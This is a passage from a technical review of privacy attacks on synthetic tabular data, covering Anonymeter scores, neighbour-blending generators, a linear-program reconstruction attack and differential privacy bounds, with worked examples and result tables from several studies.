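| Nonparametric copula | 0.398 / 0.231 / 0.175 | 0.021 / 0.022 / 0.017 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.036 / 0.026 / 0.028 | 0.039 / 0.070 / 0.036 |
| CTGAN | 0.028 / 0.026 / 0.036 | 0.065 / 0.042 / 0.043 |
| TVAE | 0.039 / 0.036 / 0.031 | 0.055 / 0.053 / 0.080 |
| TableDiffusion | 0.064 / 0.027 / 0.032 | 0.208 / 0.135 / 0.490 |

The nonparametric copula produced the best data and had by far the highest risk. Its membership risk was also high, between 0.31 and 0.56, which suggests that its output stayed very close to individual records. Among the other four generators, worse data did not reliably mean lower risk. TableDiffusion's quality error was three to eleven times as large as CTGAN's, but its risk was about the same on the two larger datasets and more than twice as high on the leukaemia data.

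This is weak evidence against diffusion models in general, because Hernandez and colleagues used default settings throughout, and these seem to have worked poorly for TableDiffusion. On the leukaemia data, adding differential privacy at ε = 1 cut TableDiffusion's quality error from 0.208 to 0.063, although noise normally makes data worse.

Differential privacy reduced the nonparametric copula's attribute risk on all three datasets, most sharply on the heart disease data, where it fell from 0.175 to 0.070. It did not significantly change CTGAN's risk, which was already close to zero.

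## Income and credit data with a control group

Trudslev and colleagues define a privacy metric as a calculation on two tables, the real one and the synthetic one. Such a score cannot separate memorization from population inference, because that requires a third table containing the records of a control group.

### How Anonymeter calculates its score

*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anonymeter, an open-source program that makes this comparison. European data protection guidance lists three risks that anonymous data must rule out: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring an unknown attribute. Anonymeter has an attack for each, and *FEST* (2025), a framework for evaluating synthetic tables, uses the same three. Only the inference attack is a reconstruction attack.

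The data owner splits the real table at random into training data and a control group, and fits the generator to the training data alone. Anonymeter then makes three sets of guesses:

1. The main attack picks random people from the training data and copies each one's hidden value from the nearest synthetic row.
2. The control attack does the same for random people from the control group.
3. The naive attack picks a random value from those the hidden attribute can take.

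Anonymeter finds the nearest row by counting a mismatch between categories as 1 and a difference between numbers as a fraction of the column's range. A guess at a numeric hidden attribute is correct if it falls within a set tolerance of the true value.

The score compares the success rates of the main and control attacks:

$$R=\frac{r_{\text{train}}-r_{\text{control}}}{1-r_{\text{control}}}$$

Suppose the hidden attribute is income, in four brackets, and each attack makes 2,000 guesses. The naive attack gets 500 right, the control attack 1,200 and the main attack 1,300. Then

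$$R=\frac{0.65-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.125$$

A later benchmark reports the numerator alone as the memorization gap. Dividing it by 0.40 accounts for memorized people who would have been easy to guess anyway. If the generator memorized 250 of the 2,000 targets, general patterns would already give the right answer for about 150 of them, so memorization would add only about 100 correct guesses, or 5% of the targets. Dividing 5% by 0.40 recovers the full memorized share, 12.5%.

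This works only if memorized people are as predictable as everyone else. If the generator memorizes mostly unusual people, who don't fit the patterns, the 100 extra guesses could come from as few as 100 people, or 5% of the targets.

The estimate is also noisy. With 2,000 guesses per attack, the 95% confidence interval for this example runs from about 0.05 to 0.20.

Giomi and colleagues checked the score on releases with a known amount of leakage. They filled each release with real records from people outside both the training data and the control group, then replaced a chosen share with exact copies of training records. Once the attacker knew 10 to 20 attributes, the score roughly matched the share of copies. With no copies, the score was about zero, even though a release made entirely of real records is ideal for population inference.

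### Anonymeter's results for CTGAN

Giomi and colleagues ran the inference attack on CTGAN and its differentially private version, DP-CTGAN, using three tables: the Adult census data, hospital discharges from Texas, and the 1940 US census. They attacked each column in turn and varied the number of known attributes from one to all the other columns. The scores below are averages over these attacks.

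| Data | Generator | Attacks that beat the naive guess | Inference risk | Utility (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | CTGAN | 86% | 0.016 | 88 |
| Adult | DP-CTGAN, ε = 32 | 77% | 0.011 | 79 |
| Texas hospitals | CTGAN | 86% | 0.010 | 88 |
| Texas hospitals | DP-CTGAN, ε = 11 | 60% | 0.010 | 71 |
| 1940 census | CTGAN | 88% | 0.029 | 74 |
| 1940 census | DP-CTGAN, ε = 28 | 85% | 0.013 | 63 |

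CTGAN memorizes very little on this measure. Its score on Adult means that memorization exposed the hidden value for roughly 1.6% of people, if memorized people are as predictable as the rest. Differential privacy lowered the score on two tables but not on the Texas data, where it reduced utility by 17 points. Even the strictest of these budgets, ε = 11, is a very weak guarantee, so the comparison is little evidence of how differential privacy performs at protective strengths.

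The averages include attackers who know only one attribute and can hardly pick out anyone's record. In the test with copied records, the score rose as attackers knew more, so the averages probably understate the risk from a well-informed attacker.

The third column matters because Anonymeter discards any attack that does no better than the naive guess. Giomi and colleagues want to avoid reporting "no risk" when the attack failed for other reasons, such as a release so poor that it misled the attacker. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the Texas comparison uneven, because the average for DP-CTGAN leaves out 40% of the attacks and the average for CTGAN only 14%.

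A risk score near zero means the generator did not memorize much on average, but it is a weak check on the quality of the data. Suppose 90% of people answer "no" to a yes/no question, and the generator draws that column independently of all the others. An attacker who copies the nearest row is right 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing at random, so the attack counts as valid. It does equally well on the control group, so the risk score is zero, even though the released data contain no information about who answers "yes".

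### Guessing income from real and synthetic records

In the opposite case, a release is useful to both researchers and attackers. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, tested CTGAN and TVAE on Adult, records of 30,000 credit card clients, and a heart disease dataset of 70,000 patients. They tuned each generator so that classifiers trained on its output would predict real outcomes almost as well as those trained on real records.

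For the reconstruction attack, they trained one classifier on synthetic records and another on real ones, then compared their balanced accuracy on held-out real people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates within each class, so always giving the same answer to a yes/no question scores 0.5. In predicting whether a person in Adult earns more than \$50,000 a year, both classifiers reached 0.73 to 0.75 with either generator, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. For race, both reached 0.33 to 0.35. Late payments by credit card clients were almost unpredictable with either classifier.

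Yavo and colleagues correctly conclude that attribute inference is no easier with synthetic data than with real data. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker normally has no access to the real data. In the London smart-meter study, synthetic data that helped an attacker as much as the real data would score about 1, the worst result.

Because the targets were held-out people, the experiment measures population inference and cannot detect memorization. This also helps explain why a privacy filter in the same study had little effect on the attack. The filter replaces synthetic rows that lie closer to a real person than that person's nearest real neighbour does, which removes near-copies of individuals but leaves the link between education and income in place. At the strictest setting, the attack's average accuracy on categorical attributes changed by between +1.8 and −6.8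 percentage points across the six releases, which Yavo and colleagues regard as ordinary variation between runs.

### What the 0.04 and 0.12 measure

Yavo and colleagues also ran Anonymeter, but only for singling out and linkage, so its scores in this study don't measure reconstruction. In the singling-out attack, the part of the risk that depends on the training records was about 0.04 for CTGAN on Adult and up to about 0.12 for TVAE on the credit data.

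In the singling-out attack, the attacker tries to produce descriptions that each fit exactly one real person. The attacker picks a random synthetic row and turns several of its values into conditions, such as "married, born in the Philippines, and aged 60 or over". If only one synthetic row fits the description, the attacker keeps it as a guess, which is correct if exactly one real person fits it. The attacker doesn't start with a target or learn a hidden attribute.

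For CTGAN on Adult, Giomi and colleagues found a singling-out risk of 0.055, more than three times the inference risk of 0.016. The later study's figure of 0.04 is close to that singling-out risk, but it is not an estimate of inference risk.

The figures can still provide some evidence about memorization. The singling-out attack had an average risk of 0.18 for CTGAN on Adult and 0.16 for TVAE on the credit data. If these are the attack's success rates on the training data, Anonymeter's formula implies success rates of about 0.15 and 0.05 on the control groups. Most of the correct descriptions of credit card clients would then depend on the training records, compared with only a minority of those on Adult. However, both the generator and the data differ between the two cases, so this comparison cannot show that TVAE memorizes more than CTGAN.

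### Generators that blend neighbouring records

Some generators build each synthetic row directly from a few similar people. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *Neighborhood Watch*. To build a row, each generator starts from one real person, called the seed, and finds the seed's $k$ nearest neighbours in the real table.

- SMOTE picks one neighbour at random and places the new row at a random point on the line between the two people.
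- Avatar compresses the records into fewer dimensions, takes a randomly weighted average of the neighbours there, and converts the result back into a full row.
- Simulant copies each column, or group of closely related columns, from a randomly chosen neighbour, then multiplies the values by random numbers close to 1.

SMOTE began as a way to add examples of a rare class to training data, but health researchers also use it to produce synthetic tables. Avatar is the basis of a commercial product, and two groups of multiple sclerosis researchers have used it to release patient data.

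Like Anonymeter, Lautraite and colleagues use people outside the generator's data, but they vary the attacker's data rather than the targets. They split the real table in half and fit the generator to one half. For each column in turn, they hide its values for the people in that half and predict them from the five nearest records, first in the release and then in the other half of the real table. The score is the share of columns predicted more accurately from the release.

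A generator that had learned the population perfectly and memorized nobody would be about as helpful to an attacker as the fresh real records, and would be more helpful than them on about half the columns. The results below are for $k=10$. The last column of the table gives the error of a model trained on each source to predict Californian house prices.

| Source | Breast cancer | AIDS trial | Californian housing | House price error |
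|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 0.235 |
| Avatar | 100% | 88% | 77.8% | 0.265 |
| Simulant | 70% | 28% | 0% | 0.577 |
| Real records | – | – | – | 0.195 |

SMOTE does badly because half of each synthetic row, on average, comes from the seed. If $x_{\text{seed}}$ and $x_{\text{nn}}$ are the records of the seed and the chosen neighbour, the new row is

$$x_{\text{synth}}=x_{\text{seed}}+\lambda\,(x_{\text{nn}}-x_{\text{seed}})$$

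where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Take a 40-year-old patient with a cholesterol level of 200 and a neighbour aged 44 with a level of 240. With $\lambda=0.25$, SMOTE produces a patient aged 41 with a level of 210. An attacker who knows that the target is 40 finds this row nearby and guesses 210. If the nearest person in a fresh sample resembled the neighbour, the guess would be 240. Blending pulls the known and hidden values towards the target together, so the row that is easiest to find also tends to have the right answer.

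For 54% to 58% of people, the nearest synthetic row was the one SMOTE had made from their own record. Raising $k$ to 20 helped only a little. SMOTE then has more neighbours to choose from, but each row still blends only two people, and the seed still contributes half on average.

Avatar looks much safer on the same check. On the breast cancer data, only 2% of patients had their own avatar as the nearest one. Yet the release was more useful than fresh real data for reconstructing patients' values in every column. This is probably because each avatar blends the seed's neighbours, so a patient's values also appear in avatars made for other people, which the check doesn't count.

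With $k=2$, the setting used for both multiple sclerosis releases, every avatar lies between two real people in the compressed space. Two avatars that are very close together probably lie on the same line, and a real person is likely to be where two such lines cross. Lautraite and colleagues used this geometry to recover 122 of the 449 breast cancer records without prior knowledge of the patients. About 80% of the records they reconstructed were correct.

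Simulant has the best scores, partly because its data is poor. Copying columns from different neighbours weakens the links between columns that a reconstruction attack relies on, and models trained on Simulant's housing data had about three times the error of models trained on real records. An attacker could reconstruct every column less accurately from a release of that quality than from fresh real data, even if the release still contained traces of individuals. Another attack in the study, which was given the full real table, found such traces. It matched 1.8% of Simulant's housing rows to the right seed, compared with 0.005% for random guessing.

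The score also counts the columns a release wins without measuring how large each win is. If the columns were independent, a release exactly as good as fresh data would win at least seven of ten columns about one time in six. Simulant's 70% on the breast cancer data is therefore weak evidence of leakage, but SMOTE won every column in both medical tables, which is strong evidence.

### Population inference and unusual people

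Subtracting the attacker's success rate on the control group removes population inference from the score, even if that inference harms people. If an attacker can infer the income of 90% of people in the training data and 90% of people outside it, Anonymeter reports a risk of zero. The score alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish the synthetic data at all.

Giomi and colleagues also dropped attacks that succeeded on more than 90% of the control group, because measuring a small extra risk on top of such a high rate would take more guesses. This removed about 7% of the inference results for the Texas data and 22% for the 1940 census. Some of those attacks probably succeeded only because nearly everyone shares the same value. Others may have been the study's strongest cases of population inference, but the published averages exclude them.

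Averages can hide memorization too. Suppose a generator copies the records of ten people with rare diseases and nobody else's among 10,000. The score should then be about 0.001. An evaluator who attacks 2,000 random people will include about two of the ten, too few to distinguish from sampling error, so the release would pass the test even though it exposes all ten patients.

Anonymeter can attack chosen people instead of random ones, but ten targets in a single release are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. An older program, Synthetic Data Release, attacks a few hand-picked outliers and refits the generator many times to get a reliable estimate. Giomi and colleagues object that results for a few outliers may not extend to the whole table, and that the method is slow. In their comparison, it needed 2,550 synthetic tables to assess inference for one generator, while Anonymeter needed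 one.

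## An experiment that randomises the secret attribute

Synthetic Data Release, the older program that attacks a few outliers and refits the generator many times, comes from *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020). In its reconstruction attack, the attacker trains a model on the release to predict the hidden attribute from the known ones. The program repeats the attack on the same person, sometimes with the person's record in the real table and sometimes with a random record in its place. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

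$$Adv=\Pr[\text{correct}\mid\text{target in the table}]-\Pr[\text{correct}\mid\text{target not in the table}]$$

Stadler and colleagues compare this advantage with the one an attacker would get from the raw table, and call the reduction the privacy gain. They targeted five unusual patients in Texas hospital records. Synthetic data from a Bayesian network gave all five close to the full gain for length of stay, but often only a low gain for race. The gain can be low even when the release leaks nothing, because the raw table may give the attacker little advantage to reduce. This was the case for race in the one patient they examined more closely.

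Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) object in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* that this attack can succeed on people who are absent from the data, so a correct guess may be only population inference. Stadler and colleagues subtract the success rate for absent targets, so the objection applies to the attack's raw success, not to the advantage. But the advantage can only be small when the attribute is easy to predict. If an attacker is right 95% of the time without the target's record, the record can add at most 5 percentage points.

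### The coin-flip game

Annamalai and colleagues solve this by making the hidden value unpredictable. Their experiment is a game between a data owner and an attacker, and the hidden attribute has two possible values:

1. The owner draws a table of real records.
2. The owner picks a random target whose combination of known attributes is unique in the table.
3. The owner flips a fair coin and replaces the target's hidden value with the result. Everyone else keeps their real value.
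4. The owner fits the generator to the altered table and produces a release.
5. The attacker receives the release and the known attributes of everyone in the table, including the target.
6. The attacker guesses the result of the coin flip.

Even perfect knowledge of the population would not help an attacker guess the coin flip, because the flip is unrelated to the target's age, job or anything else about them. Other people's records contain no information about it either. The flip can affect the release only through the target's own record, so a success rate reliably above 50% shows that the generator memorized something about that record, even if it did not copy it.

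A control group serves the same purpose but compares different people, whereas the game compares two versions of the same person's record. The game requires refitting the generator for every guess. Like Anonymeter's score, its result excludes population inference.

### Solving for everyone at once

The attack adapts an older method for reconstructing a table from published counts. The attacker takes slightly wrong counts from the release and looks for the hidden values that best fit them, solving for everyone in the table at once.

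Each person $i$ gets a variable $t_i$ between 0 and 1, the attacker's estimate of that person's hidden value. Two known values, such as "woman" and "in her 70s", define a group $G_j$. The attacker already has everyone's known attributes and can count the real people in the group, $N_j$. The release supplies $p_j$, the share of synthetic rows in that group with the hidden value "yes". If the release is accurate, about $p_jN_j$ real people in the group have that value. The attacker then solves

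$$\min\sum_j|e_j|\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_j=p_jN_j-\sum_{i\in G_j}t_i,\qquad 0\le t_i\le1$$

where $e_j$ is the mismatch for group $j$. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables. The attacker rounds the target's $t_i$ to 0 or 1 to get the guess.

Annamalai and colleagues call the shares $p_j$ three-way conditional queries, because each involves two known attributes and the hidden one. A plain three-way query would measure the fraction of the whole release that consists of women in their 70s with diabetes. That fraction is also wrong whenever the release has too many or too few women in their 70s, even though the attacker knows the true number. Using conditional queries instead raised the attack's success by up to 11 percentage points.

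Here is an invented case with four real patients. The attacker wants to know whether Ann has diabetes.

| Patient | Age | Sex | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70s | F | North |
| Beth | 70s | F | South |
| Carl | 70s | M | North |
| Dana | 30s | F | North |

No two of Ann's attributes single her out, since she shares each pair with someone else. But other pairs do single out Beth, Carl and Dana. Suppose the release gives these shares:

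| Group | Share with diabetes in the release | Real people in the group | Estimated number with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70s, F | 90% | Ann, Beth | 1.8 |
| 70s, North | 55% | Ann, Carl | 1.1 |
| F, North | 45% | Ann, Dana | 0.9 |
| 70s, South | 90% | Beth | 0.9 |
| 70s, M | 10% | Carl | 0.1 |
| 30s, F | 10% | Dana | 0.1 |

Subtracting Beth's 0.9 from 1.8 leaves 0.9 for Ann. The same subtraction gives 1.0 using Carl and 0.8 using Dana. The linear program returns the middle estimate, $t_{\text{Ann}}=0.9$, with a total mismatch of 0.2. Assuming that Ann doesn't have diabetes would raise the smallest possible mismatch to 2.7. The attacker therefore guesses "yes", without needing a synthetic row that resembles Ann.

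With 1,000 people, the attacker needs many such groups. Annamalai and colleagues had only about 100 two-way queries (one known attribute plus the hidden one) per game, which was too few for the attack to work, but they had about 5,000 three-way queries. There are far more four-way queries, but their answers are less accurate, and using them did not improve on three-way queries alone.

### Results for tables of 1,000 records

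The researchers played the game 500 times against each generator, using tables of 1,000 records from two sources. The first is the American Community Survey for California, which has 16 attributes, and the attacker guesses a person's sex. The second is a record of San Francisco fire department responses to calls, which has ten attributes, and the attacker guesses whether the unit provides advanced life support. The fire department records describe dispatches rather than people, so they are useful for testing the method but provide little evidence about anyone's privacy.

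The attack on Relaxed Adaptive Projection (RAP), using a million synthetic rows, was right 87.4% of the time on the survey data and 94.8% on the fire data. RAP adjusts a set of synthetic rows until chosen counts match the real ones. The researchers set it to match every three-way count, which is exactly the information the linear program needs, and they acknowledge that this makes RAP especially vulnerable.

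The attack also performed well above chance against BayNet, which uses the same kind of Bayesian network as PrivBayes but without the noise. The attack's AUC exceeded 0.75 on both tables, where guessing gives 0.5.

Against CTGAN, the attack stayed close to 50% at every release size, as it did against independent sampling. This agrees with CTGAN's very low inference risk under Anonymeter. However, CTGAN's data were poor. Annamalai and colleagues measured the average relative error of three-way counts, ignoring real counts of 10 or fewer, and treated 0.20 as the limit for usable data. CTGAN's error never fell below 0.66 on the survey data or 0.70 on the fire data, so its releases could hardly reveal a change in one person's record.

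An average of 50% over random targets can also hide a few exposed people. When Stadler and colleagues ran a membership attack on CTGAN, one of their five unusual Texas patients had a privacy gain of almost zero, meaning the release exposed the patient's presence nearly as clearly as the raw table would.

No generator without differential privacy combined an error below 0.20 with an attack success below 60%. BayNet came closest on the survey data, where a release of 1,000 rows had an error of 0.17 and the best attack was right 60.8% of the time. The 60% limit is a rough guide because, as the researchers note, nobody has agreed on how much success in such a game counts as a serious breach.

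### Why larger releases leak more

An owner who has fitted a generator can draw as many rows from it as they like. For RAP, the number made a large difference:

| Synthetic rows | Attack success, survey / fire | RAP's error, survey / fire | CTGAN's error, survey / fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% / 54.8% | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 72.2% / 73.0% | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% / 94.8% | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.70 |

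(Elsewhere the paper gives 65% and 69% for the most successful attack on RAP at 1,000 rows, so the middle row is less certain than the others.)

Random variation between draws explains the pattern. In a group of 20 real people, 2% of the table, changing one person's hidden value moves the share of the group with that value by 5 percentage points. A release of 1,000 rows has about 20 rows in the group, and their share varies by about 11 points from one draw to the next, which hides the change. A release of a million rows has about 20,000 in the group, and the variation shrinks to about 0.4 points, so the change becomes visible.

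The extra rows help an attacker more than they help most researchers, because the real survey table of 1,000 people is itself a sample of California's population. When Annamalai and colleagues redrew 1,000 rows from that table, the error was 0.15, and the table's own error in representing California should be similar. Going from 1,000 synthetic rows to a million therefore cuts RAP's error about the people in the table from 0.15 to 0.01, but its error about the population only from roughly 0.21 to 0.15.

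CTGAN's error levelled off at about 1,000 rows because the remaining error came from the model rather than from the random draw of rows.

A test on a small release can therefore understate the risk of a larger one from the same generator. Annamalai and colleagues recommend testing large releases too, even when the owner plans to publish a small one.

Extra rows may reveal only a limited amount. In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) studied a differentially private linear model that turns random numbers into rows. They proved that releasing a small number of rows leaks less than releasing the model's parameters, as long as the owner keeps the model and the random numbers secret. If the attacker chooses those numbers, a single row can leak as much as the whole model.

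Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, extended the result to releases of any size. If the model's parameters are bounded, the leakage levels off below that of the model itself. The ratio between the two is at most roughly

$$\frac{C^2}{d/k+C^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of random inputs per row, $k$ is the number of columns, and $C$ is the maximum size of the parameters relative to the noise. With $d/k=9$ and $C=1$, an endless release leaks about a tenth as much as the model. The proof covers only linear generators, so it gives no guarantee for RAP or CTGAN.

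### The most that differential privacy allows

Differential privacy puts a cap on success in the coin-flip game, whatever the attack and however many rows the owner releases. Let $a$ be the probability that the attacker guesses "yes" when the coin says yes, and $b$ the probability of guessing "yes" when it says no. The attacker's success rate is

$$s=\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

The two possible tables differ only in one person's record, so the definition requires

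$$a\le e^{\varepsilon}b\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-b\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-a)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $2s\le e^{\varepsilon}(2-2s)$, and therefore

$$s\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The cap is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10. These figures assume that neighbouring tables have the same size and differ in one person's record. In some versions of the definition, neighbouring tables instead differ by one added or removed record. Changing a value then takes two steps, removing the old record and adding the new one, which doubles ε in the formula and raises the cap at ε = 1 to 88%.

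No general argument can lower the cap, because randomised response reaches it. In this method, the owner publishes the true value with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite value otherwise. Golob and colleagues point out that it satisfies differential privacy, yet the published value is true at least 90% of the time once ε reaches about 2.2.

Practical generators spread their noise over many counts, so real attacks can succeed far less often than the cap allows. Annamalai and colleagues tested PrivBayes and RAPsoftmax, a differentially private version of RAP. At ε = 10, the linear program's success rate against a million survey rows was 49%, no better than guessing and 38.4 points lower than for ordinary RAP. The formal guarantee at that budget allows almost perfect success.

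Most of these releases were not usable by the researchers' standard. The table gives the error in three-way counts for a million rows.

| ε | Cap on success | RAPsoftmax error, survey / fire | PrivBayes error, survey / fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.37 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.81 |
| 100 | almost exactly 100% | 0.15 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.49 |

Only RAPsoftmax at ε = 100 on the survey data got below 0.20. On that data, it also balanced error and attack success better than any generator without differential privacy. But the formal guarantee at ε = 100 is worthless, so the only evidence of protection is that the attacks the researchers tried failed.

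The most effective attack also varies between private generators. Against PrivBayes, the classifier attack from Stadler and colleagues did better than the linear program. At ε = 100, the classifier attack's success was up to 23 points higher with a million rows than with 100 rows.

The cap also depends on correct software. Stadler and colleagues ran a membership attack on existing programs for PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, a differentially private GAN, at ε = 0.1. The guarantee implied a privacy gain above 0.89 for everyone, but two of the five unusual Texas patients had gains below 0.1. Both programs had read the list of categories and the range of each numeric column directly from the real data, without noise, so a patient with a unique category or an extreme value changed what could appear in the release. After the researchers supplied this information separately, most of the results were consistent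 with the guarantee. This fault would not reveal the coin flip, because other people in the table already have both hidden values, but it could expose a person whose hidden value is rare.

### The 2026 retest

The linear program did better overall than two older attacks, the classifier and a search for the nearest synthetic record, on releases of 100,000 rows or more, but an older attack did better on releases of 1,000 or 10,000 rows. Golob and colleagues later compared the linear program with ordinary prediction methods on eight yes/no targets, using real hidden values instead of coin flips. The attacker knew all the other attributes. Their score weights both values equally, as balanced accuracy does, and is averaged over all their generators. The number in brackets is the memorization gap in percentage points.

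| Data and hidden attribute | Linear program | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1,000 people: income | 63.3 (4.0) | 67.0 (5.5) | 70.1 (2.5) | 63.7 (5.3) |
| Adult, 1,000 people: sex | 66.1 (3.2) | 75.1 (3.9) | 75.1 (2.8) | 67.3 (5.7) |
| Adult, 10,000 people: income | 67.9 (2.4) | 69.6 (4.1) | 71.8 (2.8) | 69.5 (4.6) |
| Adult, 10,000 people: sex | 76.1 (2.3) | 80.4 (3.3) | 80.6 (1.3) | 75.2 (4.0) |
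| Arizona census, 10,000 people: sex | 63.8 (1.2) | 70.8 (3.8) | 71.1 (1.3) | 66.6 (4.2) |
| Health survey, 1,000 people: diabetes | 59.4 (6.1) | 58.4 (6.4) | 60.2 (5.0) | 60.7 (7.1) |
| Health survey, 1,000 people: high blood pressure | 63.0 (5.5) | 68.1 (6.2) | 65.2 (2.9) | 64.3 (7.4) |
| Health survey, 1,000 people: stroke | 58.8 (7.3) | 56.0 (5.7) | 57.5 (4.1) | 59.1 (7.5) |

The random forest beat the linear program on six of the eight targets, and the neural network beat it on seven. But when the hidden values are real, population inference counts as success, and a neural network is good at learning general patterns. Those patterns are useless in the coin-flip game, so the memorization gap is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the linear program usually did better than the neural network, but the nearest-record attack beat the linear program on all eight targets.

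These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The averages include releases that retain real records, where a simple lookup works very well, and RAP is not among the generators. Golob and colleagues also used far fewer than a million synthetic rows (10,000 in the larger Adult test). Annamalai and colleagues had already found an older attack to be stronger at that size. The linear program seems to be most useful against very large releases from generators that reproduce counts closely.

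It is also awkward to use on attributes with many values. On race, which has five categories, it scored 28.0% against the random forest's 27.1% with 1,000 people, and 34.5% against 33.9% with 10,000. Golob and colleagues judged these gains too small to justify the extra computation.

### Knowing everyone else's attributes

The linear program needs the known attributes of every person in the table to count the real people in each group, and most attackers have far less information than that.

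Annamalai and colleagues argue that the assumption can hold when an organisation publishes the same people's data twice. Their example is the US Survey of Income and Program Participation, which the Census Bureau releases both as ordinary records and as synthetic data that also draws on confidential tax records. An attacker could take the known attributes from the first release and use the second to guess a value from the tax records. The argument is weaker for a hospital that publishes only a synthetic table, because an outsider would first have to find out who the patients are.

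Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025), in *DeSIA*, tested a less informed attacker, who has the target's other attributes and a separate dataset from a similar population, but not the attributes of everyone in the table. They randomised the hidden value for every person rather than for the target alone, which also gives a random baseline but removes the real links between the hidden attribute and the rest of the table. On published counts from US census data, the attack had a true positive rate of 14% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack targets counts rather than synthetic rows, but it shows that an attacker can extract individual values from aggregates without a full list of the people counted.

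The two older attacks in the coin-flip experiment also needed only the released synthetic data and the target's own known attributes. With a million rows from RAP, the better of them guessed the secret attribute correctly about 78% of the time on the survey data and 90% on the fire data. An attacker who knew nothing about anyone else in the table could therefore have exploited most of RAP's leakage.

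## A benchmark of fourteen attacks on thirteen generators

The studies described so far used different data, attackers and scores, so their rankings are hard to combine. Golob and colleagues ran fourteen attacks against data produced by thirteen methods and used the same score throughout. Eleven of the methods are generators: Synthpop, CTGAN, TVAE, TabDDPM, ARF and six with differential privacy (MST, AIM, PrivBayes, PrivSyn, MWEM-PGM and PrivateGSD). The other two, cell suppression and rank swapping, delete or alter real records.

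The project grew out of the Collaborative Research Cycle, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up to study deidentification methods. In *Understanding Data Deidentification*, NIST invited researchers to spend March to June 2025 trying to reconstruct the attribute values of targeted individuals. Golob and colleagues came first in the competition for both sets of known attributes. For one set, their winning entries used two of the simplest attacks, nearest record and naive Bayes.

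### A score that gives rare values equal weight

The score, $R_{adv}$, gives a correct guess more weight when the true value is rare. For a hidden attribute with $C$ possible values, it amounts to

$$R_{adv}=\frac1C\sum_{v}\frac{\text{people with value }v\text{ whom the attacker gets right}}{\text{people with value }v}$$

Suppose 900 people in a table don't have a disease and 100 do. An attacker who always answers "no" is right about all of the healthy people and none of the patients, so $R_{adv}$ is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, although 90% of the guesses are correct. The attacker from the first section, who found 80 of the 100 patients and wrongly flagged 100 healthy people, had a lower accuracy of 88% but a higher $R_{adv}$ of (80% + 89%)/2, or about 84%.

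Always guessing an attribute's most common value scores $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of possible values, no matter how unevenly the values are distributed. In the main experiment on the Adult census data, the attacker knows age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status, and guesses nine other attributes. This strategy scores 50% for income, which has two values, about 1% for capital gains, which has 98, and 10.5% on average over all nine. In the health survey, where most attributes are yes/no questions, it scores 42.5%. $R_{adv}$ does not subtract this baseline, so a raw score of 45% would be alarming on Adult but only 2.5 points above the baseline on the health survey.

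### How the strongest attack works

Most of the attacks train a separate classifier for each hidden attribute. They ignore a useful clue, which is that hidden attributes are related to each other. An attacker who is fairly sure that someone is a manager has learned something about that person's income. CoBP-RA, a new attack that had the highest average score, makes use of such clues:

1. For each hidden attribute, it trains a random forest on the release. Each forest gives a probability for every value the target might have.
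2. It links the attributes in a tree, keeping the strongest two-column links in the release, much as MST does.
3. It finds the 100 synthetic rows closest to the target on the known attributes. For each link, it calculates how much more often two values occur together in those rows than they would by chance.
4. It passes messages along the links (belief propagation), so that the probabilities for one attribute shift those for the next. Attributes with uncertain values have less influence.
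5. It nudges the results towards the overall frequencies in the release, then guesses the most probable value of each attribute.

Here is an invented case. The forests give the target a 90% chance of being a manager and a 45% chance of a high income, so the attacker would guess "low". Among the 100 nearest synthetic rows, 50 are managers, 40 have a high income, and 30 are both. Chance alone would put 20 in both groups, so the pair "manager, high income" gets a factor of 30/20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for managers with low incomes, 0.5 for other people with high incomes, and 1.33 for other people with low incomes. The message from occupation to income is then

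$$\text{high: }0.9\times1.5+0.1\times0.5=1.40,\qquad\text{low: }0.9\times0.67+0.1\times1.33=0.73$$

Because the attacker is uncertain about the occupation, CoBP-RA weakens the message by raising both numbers to the power 0.53, which gives 1.20 and 0.85. Multiplying these by the forest's probabilities gives 0.45 × 1.20 = 0.54 for a high income and 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.47 for a low one. The probability of a high income rises from 45% to about 54%, which changes the guess from low to high.

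The attack uses nearby rows in step 3 because the forests' predictions already reflect the known attributes. If educated people are both more often managers and better paid, a table built from all rows would count the effect of education twice.

### Results on 10,000 Adult records

The table gives $R_{adv}$ in percent, averaged over the nine hidden attributes and over five separate samples of 10,000 people.

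| Release | Random forest | Nearest record | Naive Bayes | CoBP-RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 52.3 | 55.7 | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM | 38.9 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 40.4 |
| Synthpop | 28.8 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| Rank swapping | 25.7 | 25.5 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
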